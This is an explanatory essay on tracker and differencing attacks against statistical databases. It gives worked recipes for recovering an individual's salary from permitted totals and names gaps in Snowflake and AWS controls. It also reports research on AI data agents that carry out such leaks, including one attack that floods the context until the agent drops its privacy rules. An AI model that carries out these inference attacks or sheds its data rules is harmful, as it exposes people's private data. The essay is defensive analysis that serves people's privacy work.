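Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker exists whenever the database has at least 4*k* records and at least 2*k* + 1 kinds of record, where two records are the same kind if they match in every category field. In the college, Cook and Knapp are the same kind, since both are female mathematics professors who earn $25K, and everyone else is unique. With *k* = 2, eight records of five kinds are enough.

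Schlorer later proved that a different condition is enough, namely that the largest kind has no more than *n* − 4*k* members. Suppose you start with an empty group and add one kind at a time with OR. The group grows from zero to *n* members, and its size can miss the range from 2*k* to *n* − 2*k* only if adding a single kind skips the whole range. That kind would need more than *n* − 4*k* members.

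Some databases have no general tracker. Suppose a database holds eight people of four kinds, with five people in one kind and one in each of the others. With *k* = 2, a general tracker would have to match exactly four people. But any condition that excludes the large kind matches at most three people, and any condition that includes it matches at least five.

Real databases seldom look like this. Schlorer found that ten characteristics were enough to tell apart 98 percent of the records in one medical database. Denning and colleagues note that, ironically, the varied records that make a database more interesting to statisticians also make it more likely to have a tracker.

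Trackers are usually easy to find. For an individual tracker, a user who knows ten facts about the target has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of dividing them into two parts to try. For a general tracker, guessing usually works. Schlorer calculated that if each value in a category is equally common, often more than 99 percent of the possible query sets are general trackers. Most ways of including some kinds of record and leaving out others match roughly half the records, and a general tracker only has to avoid matching too few or too many. Real categories are less even, and the 1979 paper acknowledged that nobody had made a definitive study of real databases.

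Denning describes a faster search from 1980, an algorithm she built with Schlorer. It starts with one group that is too small and another, the whole database, that is too large. It adds to the first and removes from the second, using a binary search to decide how much, until one of them falls within the permitted range. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible combinations of attributes. Denning's textbook has a sample database of students with 820,000 possible combinations of sex, subject, year, test score and grade average, and the base-2 logarithm of 820,000 is about 20. When Denning and Schlorer tried the method on a medical database, one or two queries were often enough.

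### Raising the minimum

An owner might respond by raising *k* until no general tracker can exist. That happens once *k* is more than a quarter of *n*, because 2*k* is then larger than *n* − 2*k* and no group can meet the requirement.

Denning and colleagues got around this with a double tracker, which can exist as long as *k* is no more than a third of *n*. It uses two conditions, T and U, where everybody in T is also in U. T must have between *k* and *n* − 2*k* members, and U between 2*k* and *n* − *k*. The user finds the total for C by adding two parts. The part outside T is the total for "C or T" minus the total for T. The part inside T is the total for U minus the total for everybody in U who is not in both C and T. Seven queries are always enough, including a few extra in case C is too large.

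In the college with *k* = 4, the mathematics department can serve as T and the professors as U, since all four mathematicians are professors. Dodd isn't in the mathematics department, so the second piece is zero. The first piece gives her political gifts as $50, because she and the mathematicians together gave $950 and the mathematicians alone gave $900.

Schlorer's union trackers work under still stricter limits, even when the database answers only questions about groups of roughly half the population. A union tracker is a set of two or more conditions with no members in common. Each condition must match at least *k* people and stay within the upper limit when one more kind of person is added. Any kind of person is outside at least one of these groups, so the user can add that kind to the group and see how much the total rises.

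In the college example with *k* = 5, neither a general nor a double tracker can exist, but the user can work with two groups, the five women and the five men who aren't administrators. Dodd is one of the women, so the user queries the men. Those five men earn $74K in total, and the five men plus Dodd earn $89K, so Dodd earns $15K. To learn about one of the men, the user would add him to the five women. The same two groups work for everybody in the college, whereas an individual tracker requires a new mask or a new split for each target.

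A union tracker takes more work when C covers many kinds of people, because the user has to add each kind separately. Denning says it is generally harder to apply than the others, especially near the limit. But it takes only two queries for a single person. She concludes that controls on query set size alone are "doomed to failure".

Higher limits also make the database much less useful. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records and sets *k* at 2,500, the largest value at which a general tracker can still exist. Researchers can no longer ask about any illness that affects fewer than a quarter of the patients, which rules out nearly every illness they might want to study. Someone who wants to learn about one particular patient can still pad the query to disguise a small group as a large one, but an honest researcher has no reason to do that.

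### What the attack required of a person in 1979

The attacker first needed access to a database that accepted arbitrary conditions. Denning and colleagues named System R and INGRES, two early relational databases, as systems to which their results applied, and SEQUEL, the forerunner of SQL, as a language that allowed the necessary conditions. A user had to be able to write such a condition correctly. In modern SQL, the third query in the Dodd example would be something like this:

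`SELECT SUM(salary) FROM staff WHERE sex = 'M' OR (sex = 'F' AND dept = 'CS' AND position = 'Professor')`

He also needed outside knowledge. A general tracker can produce any refused total without it, but linking that total to a named person requires facts about the person. The number of facts needed depends on the data. *Security Engineering* cites a study of 1,000 medical records in which no combination of three attributes isolated anybody, four attributes isolated one person, and ten isolated most people. A colleague or relative could easily know four such facts about someone, and perhaps ten.

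The rest is a routine:

1. Write a condition C from the known facts about the target.
2. Choose a broad condition T, such as "male", and ask for the counts of T and not T. If the database refuses either, choose another T.
3. Ask for the counts of "C or T" and "C or not T", and subtract the size of the database from their sum.
4. If the result is more than 1, add another known fact to C and repeat step 3.
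5. Once the result is 1, ask the same four questions about salary instead of counts, and do the same subtraction.

Only the first step requires knowledge of the target. The second is a guess that will probably succeed, and a short program could do the rest. The user also did not need to know *k*, since he could tell from the refusals when a group was too small or too large.

In the earlier sum, *c*(combine) is therefore tiny for anyone who knows the method, and *c*(ask) is the effort of writing a handful of similar queries. Most users lacked the idea, since few people who want to know a colleague's salary would think of asking about all the men in the college plus one woman. The mathematics is simple. In *Mathematical techniques for circumventing query-set-size control in a statistical database*, the abstract of a 2002 conference talk, Sklar recommended trackers as a topic for students who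 aren't majoring in mathematics.

Anderson wrote in 2001 that even the developers of many privacy systems were unaware of the research on trackers and repeated mistakes from the 1960s. So a minimum group size could appear to work for years if neither the database's designers nor its users knew that padding a query could get around it.

### Exact answers or complete secrecy

Denning and colleagues concluded that severe limits on the size of query sets can make a database useless for statistics without securing its records. In their view, an owner can't promise complete secrecy for individuals while also giving exact statistics for any group a user defines, and must relax one of these before anyone should believe the database is secure.

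That conclusion applies to size limits used alone. Denning and Schlorer still thought the limits were worth combining with other protections, partly because they are trivial to implement. A minimum size takes little computation to check, and it stops a user who simply asks for the salary of the female computer science professors.

According to *Security Engineering*, New Zealand's national health information system rejected any statistical query based on fewer than six patients. An attacker could get around that by asking about six patients and then about the same six plus the target. Tighter query controls would have made the database less useful, so the designers instead restricted access to a small number of specially cleared medical statisticians. These statisticians were better able than most people to carry out a tracker attack, so the protection now depended on their trustworthiness.

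## How well do current AI agents combine queries, and do they hold back?

New Zealand's health system let only a few cleared statisticians query its records. A company that gives all its staff a data agent lets everyone there query its data with a statistician's skill, provided the agent can combine queries the way a tracker does and doesn't refuse to. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested both conditions together on four open-source agents and two commercial ones.

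### Attacks with and without a plan

Two of the 14 kinds of attack in the study work by combining permitted answers. In one, the user plans a series of harmless-looking requests and combines the answers himself, much as an attacker in 1979 would have, but he doesn't have to write the queries. In the other, he only states a goal and the agent does the planning. The second is the greater threat to access rules that relied on unskilled users.

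For each kind of attack, the researchers used five templates that worked in different ways and had a language model fit each one to the real tables and columns of five business databases, producing 25 test prompts. They fixed all the prompts in advance and ran each one once per system. The open-source agents were DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA. The commercial ones were Databricks Genie Code and the conversational agent in Google's BigQuery, which the researchers tested in May 2026.

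They graded each attack by how far its effects spread, from 0 (blocked) to 4 (reaching the host computer, the network or files outside the agent's workspace). They counted any grade above 0 as a success, including an unauthorised effect confined to a single response. This threshold is sensible for leaks, because one response is enough to reveal a tax bill. But an attack could count as a success without the agent recovering the exact figure, so some successes may be partial.

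| System | User plans each step | Agent plans from one goal |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-source agents | 8–44% | 20–40% |
| Databricks | 0% | 4% |
| BigQuery | 12% | 12% |

Each of the 25 prompts accounts for four percentage points, so the user-planned attack succeeded three times on BigQuery and never on Databricks. Chance could easily produce that gap. If the prompts were a random sample of possible attacks, which they aren't, zero successes in 25 attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 11 percent. The gap between the commercial services and the worst open-source agents is too large to attribute to chance.

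The prompts also followed a fixed script. A real snooper who gets a refusal can reword the request or try another route, so these rates apply to someone who runs through the script once and gives up.

### What a low rate can mean

A low rate may mean that the agent recognised the attack and refused, that it wasn't good enough at analysis to carry the attack out, or that it never reached the database. DataInterpreter often failed to connect its task to the database, and Wang and colleagues attribute its low exposure to this limitation, not to any defence. Across all the attacks meant to make an agent do something unauthorised, DataInterpreter had the largest share of the most serious outcomes, 9.3 percent.

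Databricks looks more like a case of refusal. In many of the failed attempts to make its agent break its rules, the agent cited a security or product policy. It also seems able to sustain a long analysis, because requests designed to trap an agent in long, pointless searches worked on it 76 to 80 percent of the time. However, the researchers tested both commercial services with their default access controls on, which limit what the agent can open. Those controls, rather than the agent's refusal, may have stopped some of the attacks.

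To see how much depends on the language model, the researchers kept one agent, DB-GPT, and changed the model inside it:

| Model inside DB-GPT | User plans each step | Agent plans from one goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 32% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |

With DeepSeek, its original model, DB-GPT matched the highest success rate among the open-source agents for both attacks. With each of the other three models, the goal-only attack worked once or twice in 25 attempts, compared with ten times with DeepSeek. These three models are hardly weaker at analysis than DeepSeek, so they seem more likely to have refused than to have been unable to carry out the attack, though the study doesn't separate the two.

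The same three models complied more often when the user supplied the steps. This may be because a goal such as "work out what this taxpayer owes" reveals the purpose, while a request for one regional total looks routine. If so, these models hold back most with users who know least about the attack.

The study didn't give the same databases and goals to any people, such as a skilled analyst or a manager who can't write a query. The comparison with the manager would be more useful here. If he would have recovered nothing on his own, then even BigQuery's three successes out of 25 exposed secrets that his lack of skill used to protect. The study also doesn't report how much time or money a successful reconstruction took, so it can't confirm the $12 in the earlier bonus example.

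### A program that searches for attacks

Automated attacks on statistical databases predate data agents. *QuerySnout* (Creţu, Cully and Houssiau, 2022) describes a program that finds such attacks without a language model. According to the paper, designing an attack on a complicated query system by hand requires a lot of careful analysis by experts and can take months.

In this set-up, the attacker knows five facts about a person and wants a yes-or-no sixth, such as whether the person has a high income. He may only ask how many people fit a description. For each of the six fields, a query can require a certain value, exclude it or ignore the field, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible queries. An attack consists of 100 queries, with repeats allowed, and a rule for deducing the secret from the answers. There are about 10¹³¹ such sets of queries, far too many to try.

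The program starts with 100 random sets of queries. It needs a copy of the protection software and some data similar to the real data, which it uses to make thousands of practice databases. It adds the target person to each one and decides the secret by coin toss, so it knows the right answer. It then runs every set of queries on the practice databases. For each set, it trains a simple statistical model on 2,000 of the databases to predict the secret from the answers, and tests the model on another 1,000. The program keeps the most accurate sets and makes new ones by copying and slightly changing their queries, for up to 200 rounds. The attacker sends only the winning set to the real database.

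Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Against Diffix, a commercial system that suppresses small groups and adds noise, the program's attacks were right 78 to 80 percent of the time on three datasets, compared with 73 to 77 percent for the best attack by human experts. Against a simplified version of TableBuilder, the Australian statistics bureau's system for census tables, the program was right about 85 percent of the time, compared with 57 to 78 percent for the best expert attack. With only ten queries, the program was still right 69 percent of the time against Diffix on one of the datasets.

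Differencing, which compares the answers to two queries that differ in one condition, accounted for at least 97 percent of the program's accuracy against Diffix, although such pairs made up less than half of the queries. The program had some help from its designers, who knew that earlier attacks used near-identical queries and built the copying step to produce them. It did less well against a system that added heavy noise under a tight privacy budget (a cap on the total privacy loss over all answers), where it was right about 64 percent of the time. A simple attack that experts already knew was right about 70 percent of the time.

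QuerySnout chooses the queries and does the arithmetic. A person still has to obtain the software, find suitable data, set up the practice databases and run the search, which most employees couldn't do.

### An agent that sets up the attack

In a later experiment, described in *AttackPilot*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave an agent that kind of preparation but had it attack machine-learning services instead. These services take an input such as a photograph of a face and return a prediction such as the person's age. The researchers later published the work as *InferPilot* (2026), the name used here for the agent.

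The agent ran up to four attacks on each service. It tried to find out whether a particular photograph was in the training data, to copy the model, to rebuild training images, and to infer a personal attribute that the service wasn't meant to reveal. Such attacks typically involve training an imitation of the target on similar data. Non-experts struggle with this because they have to choose the data, the type of model and the training settings, and a poor choice of any one can ruin the attack.

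InferPilot needs only a short description of the service, a way to access it, and the format of its inputs and outputs. One agent decides which attacks are possible and starts a separate agent for each. Those agents pick the data and settings, run the attack and write a report in plain language. InferPilot, running on GPT-4o, completed every attack in all five runs on each of 20 services that the researchers had built. A run took 17 minutes on average and cost $0.63.

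The researchers compared the agent with a human expert who used a standard toolkit. The agent was 1.0 percentage points less accurate at detecting training data and 2.4 points less accurate at inferring attributes, but its copied models were 2.8 points more accurate. The expert had better information, including how the target had been trained, but used the toolkit's default settings for every service. So the agent roughly matched an expert doing a routine job, which may be some way below the best an expert could do.

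Much of InferPilot's skill came from the researchers, who supplied working attack scripts, datasets, models and step-by-step guidance for each difficult choice. A general-purpose agent with the same scripts, datasets and models, but without the guidance or the division of labour, completed only 26.3 percent of its runs. The need for expert help offers limited protection, because experts only have to write the guidance once, and anyone with a copy can then run the attacks for the price of the computing.

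Every run finished, so GPT-4o evidently didn't refuse. The researchers present InferPilot as a tool for owners and auditors who want to check a service, and they plan to manually review everyone who asks for it. But an audit and an attack use the same steps, and a model inside the agent can't easily identify the user or their purpose.

### Tests on newer models

These rates are not reliable estimates for agents sold in December 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and all the models in the DB-GPT comparison were available by June, when Wang and colleagues published. A newer model may plan queries better, which would raise the rates, or may recognize sooner what the combined answers reveal, which would lower them.

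Later tests include newer models but measure different things. *SwarmLeak* (November 2026) put five models in charge of confidential records in workplace group chats and told them to keep the records secret. A single attacker got protected information from Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in 99.4 percent of runs, from GLM 5.2 in 0.6 percent, and from Muse Glimmer 30B in none. GLM 5.2 looked up protected information in 64.3 percent of its runs but almost always kept it out of its replies. Teams of attackers with the same total computing allowance did no better than one attacker.

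That experiment measured whether models hand over secrets they hold, and such a secret is easier to recognise than one spread over several totals. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing how models combine queries, though it uses written messages and no database. It asks models to find groups of clues that together reveal a private fact. A small model trained for the task did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model that had only received instructions. This suggests that training can teach models to notice such combinations.

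### Training an agent to refuse

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this with database queries in *SAFENLIDB*. In their running example, a school forbids access to the names of students with learning disabilities. A user asks for the names of all students, and then for the names of those without a learning disability. Neither answer breaks the rule by itself, but the names missing from the second list are the forbidden ones. The agent should therefore answer the first question and refuse the second.

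The model receives the database's structure, the privacy rules in ordinary language, the earlier questions with their queries, and the new question. It first reasons about whether another answer would reveal something forbidden, then writes the query. The system blocks the query if the model judged it unsafe.

The researchers needed many examples of such conversations, but few existed, so they used a larger model to generate privacy rules for 2,000 artificial databases, along with sequences of questions that broke those rules in nine ways. They also made harmless versions, for instance by replacing the one query that completed an attack. This produced 28,883 examples, each with one to three questions and a written chain of reasoning.

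They used these to train two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in two stages. The models first learned to imitate the written reasoning. Each model then produced eight answers to each example, and the researchers paired answers that were right about both safety and the query with answers that got at least one of these wrong. If an answer got only one wrong, they replaced its correct half with the matching text from the good answer, so that the pair differed only in the mistake. The model then learned to prefer the version without the mistake.

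The table gives the share of conversations that each model classified correctly as safe or unsafe. ShieldSQL is the researchers' own set of 540 conversations, and SecureSQL is an earlier benchmark.

| Model | ShieldSQL | SecureSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before training | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3 8B after training | 84.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B before training | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B after training | 81.9% | 63.1% |
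| GPT-4o, instructions only | 79.1% | 60.2% |

The ShieldSQL results probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers built that test with the same process they used for the training examples. On SecureSQL, the trained models did only moderately better than chance. Much of Llama's improvement on that benchmark came from fewer false alarms, and it caught fewer than half of the direct attacks, down from 74 percent before training.

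The most relevant ShieldSQL category covers attacks that deduce a secret from totals and averages. The trained Llama model caught 80 percent of these, while GPT-4o caught 50 percent. But the Llama model also blocked about 16 percent of the harmless conversations, compared with about 9 percent for GPT-4o. An analyst who is refused in one in six legitimate conversations will soon look for another way to reach the data.

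Most models became less accurate as conversations grew longer, though the trained ones declined less. But no training example had more than three questions, and a general tracker can take five queries to reveal its first secret. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method still performs well below human experts.

A snooper can also try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent one-in-five chance of getting past the agent, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Attempts at the same secret aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower, or higher for someone who learns from each refusal. But the owner can log refusals, and five in a row about one colleague's bonus would be worth investigating.

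Refusing is harder when several agents each hold part of the data, because no single agent sees the whole attack. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tested two remedies. When each agent reasoned about what the questioner might be trying to learn, leaks fell but the agents became noticeably less useful. Letting the agents consult each other before answering balanced privacy and usefulness better.

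### Keeping the rules in view

Most companies won't train their own model but will write the rules into the agent's instructions, which works only as long as the model keeps following them. In another of Wang and colleagues' attacks, the user asks innocent questions until the results push the rules out of the limited text the model can process at once, then repeats a request that the agent would have refused at the start. This worked in up to 64 percent of attempts on the open-source agents and 24 percent on BigQuery, but never on Databricks. The researchers recommend pinning the policy in the model's instructions for the whole session. Databricks' results fit that advice, but the service differs from the others in many ways and no test isolated the effect of pinning.

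Instructions also have more effect on what an agent tells the user than on what it does. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, gave four models office tasks in simulated business software, with and without six rules for handling data. The rules cut the share of final answers that contained an exact protected value from 27.5 to 3.7 percent. But protected data still reached the model in 52.1 percent of trials, compared with 55.1 percent without the rules. It seems the agent often looked up protected data and then left it out of its answer.

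Relying on the model's discretion is weak protection against a combined-query attack, because the agent has already run the queries and the model must withhold the secret in every later reply. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) found that models sometimes ignore their instructions even in the easy case, where the query names a table or column that the user's role may not read. Neither written policies nor extra training reliably stopped this. The benchmark does not test whether models protect secrets that can be inferred from permitted data.

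Millstone and colleagues' remedy is a checkpoint outside the model that filters each request and response by fixed rules. With it, the share of trials with any recorded violation fell from 57.6 to 0.2 percent. However, four final answers still contained an exact protected value that had never reached the model, because the agent had inferred it from what the checkpoint let through. In another trial, the number of rows left after filtering revealed a protected fact. The checkpoint enforces rules about single requests far better than a model does, but in this experiment it had no rule about what several answers reveal together.

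### The agent a user brings

All of this restraint comes from an agent that the owner controls. In the bonus example, the manager used the agent his company gave him. He could instead install his own, give it his database login and have it send the same permitted queries. Millstone and colleagues write that an agent with a person's credential "inherits the person's reach". The database receives a valid login and a valid request for a total, neither of which shows which model wrote the request or what the user plans to do with the answer.

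The owner can't train that agent, write its instructions or see its refusals. The companies that make the models can train them to refuse, but the user chooses which model to use. In the DB-GPT comparison, the goal-only attack succeeded between 4 and 40 percent of the time, depending on the model. A snooper would pick the model with the 40 percent rate. He could also retrain an open model on his own computer, using examples of the attack instead of examples of refusal.

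A company can close this route by issuing no database logins, so that its own agent is the only way in. But many analysts need to write their own queries, and they would no longer be able to. The user's agent could also still carry out the user-planned attack by asking the company's agent for one total at a time and doing the subtraction elsewhere. To prevent this, the company's agent would have to detect the pattern in requests that look like ordinary work and may be spread over many sessions.

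Refusal still has some value, because most people who wonder about a colleague's bonus would just ask the agent on their screen, and a refusal would probably stop them. It wouldn't stop someone willing to spend an evening setting up another agent. An owner who relies on refusal therefore still has an access rule that depends on users lacking a skill, but the skill is now knowing which agent to use and how to phrase the request.

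## Does refusing small or overlapping queries stop it?

A database can also refuse queries itself, using rules that apply to every agent. The most common rule, a minimum group size, blocks direct questions about one person. But Denning and colleagues showed that a tracker can almost always get around it, and raising the minimum mostly hurts honest users.

Other rules try to stop users from subtracting one answer from another. The owner can limit how many people two groups may share, cap the number of queries, blank out cells in a table, or answer only for groups chosen in advance. Adam and Wortmann compared most of these methods in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (1989) and found that all of them allowed at least partial disclosure, meaning a user could narrow down a secret value even without learning it exactly.

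### Limiting the overlap

In the tracker attack on Dodd, the user compared the men's total salary with the total for the men plus Dodd. Those two groups share seven people, and an owner could forbid queries that overlap that much. Dobkin and colleagues worked out how much such a limit helps. In their model, a user may ask for the sum over any *k* people, but no two queries may have more than *r* people in common. The user already knows the values of *m* people and wants to learn one more.

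Suppose he succeeds with *t* queries. Whatever arithmetic he used, it comes down to multiplying each total by some number and adding the results, so that everyone cancels out except the target and the people he already knew about. Now pick any total that he used. It covers *k* people, and at most *m* + 1 of them are the target or people with known values. The others, at least *k* − *m* − 1 people, have to cancel, and a person can cancel only by appearing in another total as well. Each other total contains at most *r* people from the first one. He therefore needs at least (*k* − *m* − 1)/*r* further totals, which gives

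*t* ≥ 1 + (*k* − *m* − 1)/*r*.

For a user who starts out knowing nobody's value, the bound works out as follows:

| Group size *k* | Largest overlap *r* | Queries needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 11 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

A real attack may need more queries than this, but not many more. For an overlap of one person, Dobkin and colleagues found an attack that takes 2*k* − 1 queries. It works in the twelve-person college with groups of three. The user picks six colleagues whom he can single out by sex, department and position, and asks for five totals:

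| Group | Total salary |
|---|---|
| Adams, Engel, Flynn | $60K |
| Grady, Irons, Jones | $33K |
| Adams, Grady, Dodd | $45K |
| Engel, Irons, Dodd | $36K |
| Flynn, Jones, Dodd | $57K |

No two of these groups share more than one person. The first two totals include each of the six colleagues once and add up to $93K. The last three include each colleague once and Dodd three times, and add up to $138K. The difference of $45K is three times Dodd's salary, so she earns $15K.

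With groups of 100, the same attack takes 199 queries and needs a database of at least 9,901 people. If the database has fewer than 5,050 people, no such attack can work, because there aren't enough people to make the other people's values cancel out.

### How many queries is too many?

Having to run 199 queries was a serious obstacle for a person in 1979. At five minutes each, they would take more than 16 hours and cost about $1,000 in labour at the $60 an hour used in the bonus example.

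The user also has to control who falls into each group, and Adam and Wortmann thought users would rarely know enough to do this. That is still plausible for anonymous patients, but less so for a company's staff, because the staff directory usually lists everyone's department, job title and office. An agent can read the directory and write all 199 conditions from it.

The number of queries is hardly an obstacle for software. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) says that a single agent could in theory send hundreds or thousands of requests a second. Even at one a second, the attack would take less than three and a half minutes. Larger groups don't change this much, because doubling the group size only doubles the number of queries.

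The bound shows when a cap on queries would work. If each query must cover 100 people and any two queries may share at most one person, a user who starts out knowing nobody's salary and gets 99 queries in his lifetime can't work out anyone's salary. If he already knows 20 colleagues' salaries, the safe cap drops to 79. Dobkin and colleagues concluded that limiting both overlap and the number of queries can protect a database.

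Agents doing legitimate work would soon reach such a cap. When Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model answer questions that needed data from two databases, it averaged 12.67 SQL queries per attempt. At that rate, an agent would use up 99 queries during its eighth task. More than half of the queries only explored what the tables and columns contained. An owner could exempt some of those, but the cap would still be tight for anyone who uses an agent every day.

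Without an overlap limit, a cap on the number of queries achieves very little, because a snooper needs only two totals to do a subtraction. AWS (2025) added such caps to Clean Rooms, a service in which companies analyse their combined data without showing each other the records. The owner of a table can limit how often partners analyse it per day, week or month, or in total. According to AWS's *AccessBudget*, use is unlimited unless the owner sets a limit. A limit of one analysis a day would only make the snooper wait a day for the second total. AWS calls these limits budgets, but they count analyses, whereas the privacy budget in differential privacy measures how much the answers reveal.

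### Keeping a record of past queries

To enforce an overlap limit, the database has to store the members of each earlier group and compare every new group with all of them. Adam and Wortmann rated the amount of computation as potentially very high. For a company with 10,000 staff and 1,000 past queries, each new query requires about 10 million simple checks, which a modern computer can do in well under a second. The amount of computation is still a problem for much larger databases.

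The loss of useful information hasn't shrunk in the same way. A database with a strict overlap limit can't give statistics for both a group and part of that group. A researcher who has asked about all patients can't then ask about the patients on a particular treatment, which is an ordinary next question.

The record also has to cover everyone who might share answers. If the database keeps a separate history for each user, one manager can ask for the men's total salary, another can ask for the total of the men plus Dodd, and they can subtract to get Dodd's salary even though neither has sent two overlapping queries. A group with 199 accounts could carry out the whole attack on a 100-person minimum with one query per account.

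If the database instead checks each new query against everyone's past queries, each user's questions restrict what everyone else can ask. Once the finance team has asked for the total pay of the sales department, nobody in the company can ask about the women in sales. A less crude check would work out what all the past answers reveal together, rather than counting the people two queries have in common.

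Google has run an overlap check for advertisers in Ads Data Hub, a service for analysing who saw their ads. Google's *Difference checks* describes how the system compares each new result with the customer's earlier ones. If campaign 123 had 400 users last time and has 401 now, the system drops that row because the counts differ by one person. If the totals over all rows are too similar to those of an earlier result, it drops the entire new result.

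Honest customers trigger this check too. The data changes between queries, so a report run twice in one day can lose rows the second time. Repeating the query again can make this worse, because each run adds to the results that later ones are checked against. Google advises against running several queries that end on the current date. Google's *Privacy checks in Ads Data Hub* now describes difference checks as a legacy alternative to adding noise, and warns that they often cause "significant and unpredictable data redaction". Difference checks also require about 50 users per row, compared with about 20 when the system adds noise.

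### Blanking out cells

Statistical agencies publish many of their results as tables, so they can decide beforehand which numbers to leave out. Adam and Wortmann illustrate this with 310 hospital patients:

| Employer | Sex | 0–20 | 21–45 | 46–65 | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | M | 24 | 2 | 9 | 49 |
| Unemployed | F | 26 | 0 | 1 | 51 |
| ABC Company | M | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| ABC Company | F | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
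| XYZ Inc. | M | 1 | 20 | 48 | 0 |
| XYZ Inc. | F | 1 | 0 | 52 | 0 |

Four cells contain a single patient. Blanking only those four wouldn't hide them, because the hospital also publishes totals. A reader who knows that there are ten unemployed patients aged 46 to 65, and that nine are men, can work out that the blank cell for women is 1. So the hospital has to blank other cells too. Adam and Wortmann's version blanks 14 of the 24 cells and keeps all the broader tables, such as patients by age and sex.

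Even this leaves very little doubt about the hidden numbers. They must be non-negative whole numbers that add up to the published totals, and only three ways of filling the 14 blanks meet those conditions. Each blank has only two possible values, which differ by one. XYZ Inc., for example, has either one or two male patients aged 20 or under. A person would find this tedious to work out, but a short program can do it instantly.

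For sums of money, census agencies use a stricter test. They hide a total if two or three contributors account for more than a set percentage of it, since a large firm could otherwise subtract its own turnover and estimate its competitor's. They must also blank extra cells so that nobody can work out the hidden total from the rest of the table, and finding the smallest set of these takes a great deal of computation. The method suits published tables better than open querying, because if users can combine conditions however they like, the owner may have to withhold whole tables.

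### Groups fixed in advance

The owner can instead sort all the records once into groups that don't overlap, and have the database answer only for whole groups or combinations of them. Suppose Dodd shares a group with Adams, the college's other computer science professor. Every permitted total then includes both of them or neither. Adding and subtracting these totals always gives both salaries the same weight, so the user can never separate them. This is true however many queries users make, even if they all pool their answers, so the database doesn't need to keep a record of past queries.

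Fixed groups can therefore protect individual salaries from a capable querier, but only if the groups are large enough. If Adams and Dodd are the only members of a group, Adams can subtract his own salary from the total and learn Dodd's. In a group of ten, nine people would have to pool what they know to expose the tenth.

The owner also has to limit which statistics the database gives out. If the two people in a group earn $85,000 and $88,000, their average is $86,500 and the standard deviation is $1,500. Together these two figures reveal both salaries, though not who earns which.

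Changes in membership can also reveal an individual's data. When a new employee joins a group, anyone who has the group's total from before and after can subtract one from the other to get that employee's value. The owner can wait until a group has at least two changes and apply them together, but the statistics are out of date until then. Adding dummy records avoids the wait but distorts the averages.

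Merging cells can remove more than half of the information in databases with many nearly empty cells. To protect the four patients who were each alone in a cell of the hospital table, Adam and Wortmann merged the men's and women's cells in three places. The merged groups contain both sexes, so the hospital can no longer report how many of its 310 patients are men. Merging neighbouring age bands instead would have lost some of the age statistics.

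In the bonus example, the company could publish bonus totals only for fixed groups of at least ten people and give managers no other access to the bonus data. The manager's agent then couldn't work out his colleague's bonus from those totals unless the manager already knew everyone else's in the group. But an HR analyst couldn't find out whether part-time staff receive smaller bonuses unless the company had grouped them separately.

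### What Snowflake and AWS offer

Snowflake, a cloud database company, lets data owners set a minimum group size through an aggregation policy. If a query produces groups below the minimum, Snowflake merges them into one unlabelled group. Snowflake announced the general availability of these policies in May 2024 (*Aggregation and Projection Policies Release Notes*, 2024).

Snowflake's *Tag-based aggregation policies* gives an example with three engineers, two salespeople and a minimum group size of three. An analyst who asks for the average salary by department gets the engineers' average but not the salespeople's. But Snowflake's *Aggregation policies* explains that queries may generally filter rows in any way. The analyst can therefore ask for the total salary of all five employees, $458,000, and then for the total without employee 2001, $373,000. Both groups are large enough, and the difference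 is that employee's salary, $85,000.

Snowflake warns that a malicious user could work out a value from a single row "with enough query attempts". In this example, two queries are enough. Snowflake recommends using aggregation policies with partners and customers whom the data owner already trusts to some extent, and advises owners to review the access history for misuse.

Owners can now also set the minimum group size in people or households instead of rows. Snowflake's *Implementing entity-level privacy with aggregation policies* gives the example of a streaming service that requires at least two rows per group, where one household has three viewing records and so passes by itself. Counting households fixes that but doesn't prevent subtraction. The setting is also easy to get wrong. If an owner uses a label to attach such a policy to many tables, the policy doesn't protect any table that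 lacks the column identifying people.

Snowflake's examples also exempt an administrator role from the minimum. Wang and colleagues warn that a data agent may connect through a shared account with broader rights than its user has. If that account has an exempt role, the minimum doesn't apply to any of the agent's users.

AWS assumes a more hostile user. Its *Considerations and limitations* tells data owners to assume that the person running queries and the other companies supplying data are all colluding to extract data about individuals. It then gives an example of two queries that each meet the minimum group size but together reveal one person's salary. The first returns the total salary in the sales department, which is $1,000,000. The second returns the total for everyone in sales whose name isn't Jane, which is $950,000. The difference, $50,000, is Jane's salary.

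AWS's main defense within the query rules is a list of columns that users may filter by, described in its *Comparison controls*. If the owner allows filters on department but not on name, the database rejects the second query about Jane, and the user would have to single her out using permitted columns. By default there is no list, and a minimum group size on its own blocks filters only on the column that identifies people, such as a user ID.

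In late 2026 the rules still left some gaps:

- The minimum doesn't apply to a plain count over a single table. Without a list of permitted columns, a user who can describe Jane uniquely can count how many people fit the description and earn more than $64,000. The answer is 1 or 0. If her salary is below $128,000, seven such questions narrow it down to within $1,000. Keeping the salary column off the list prevents this.
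- Users may always compare a column with zero, even if it isn't on the list. If only one person in sales received no bonus, the department's total salary minus the total for those with a bonus above zero is that person's salary.
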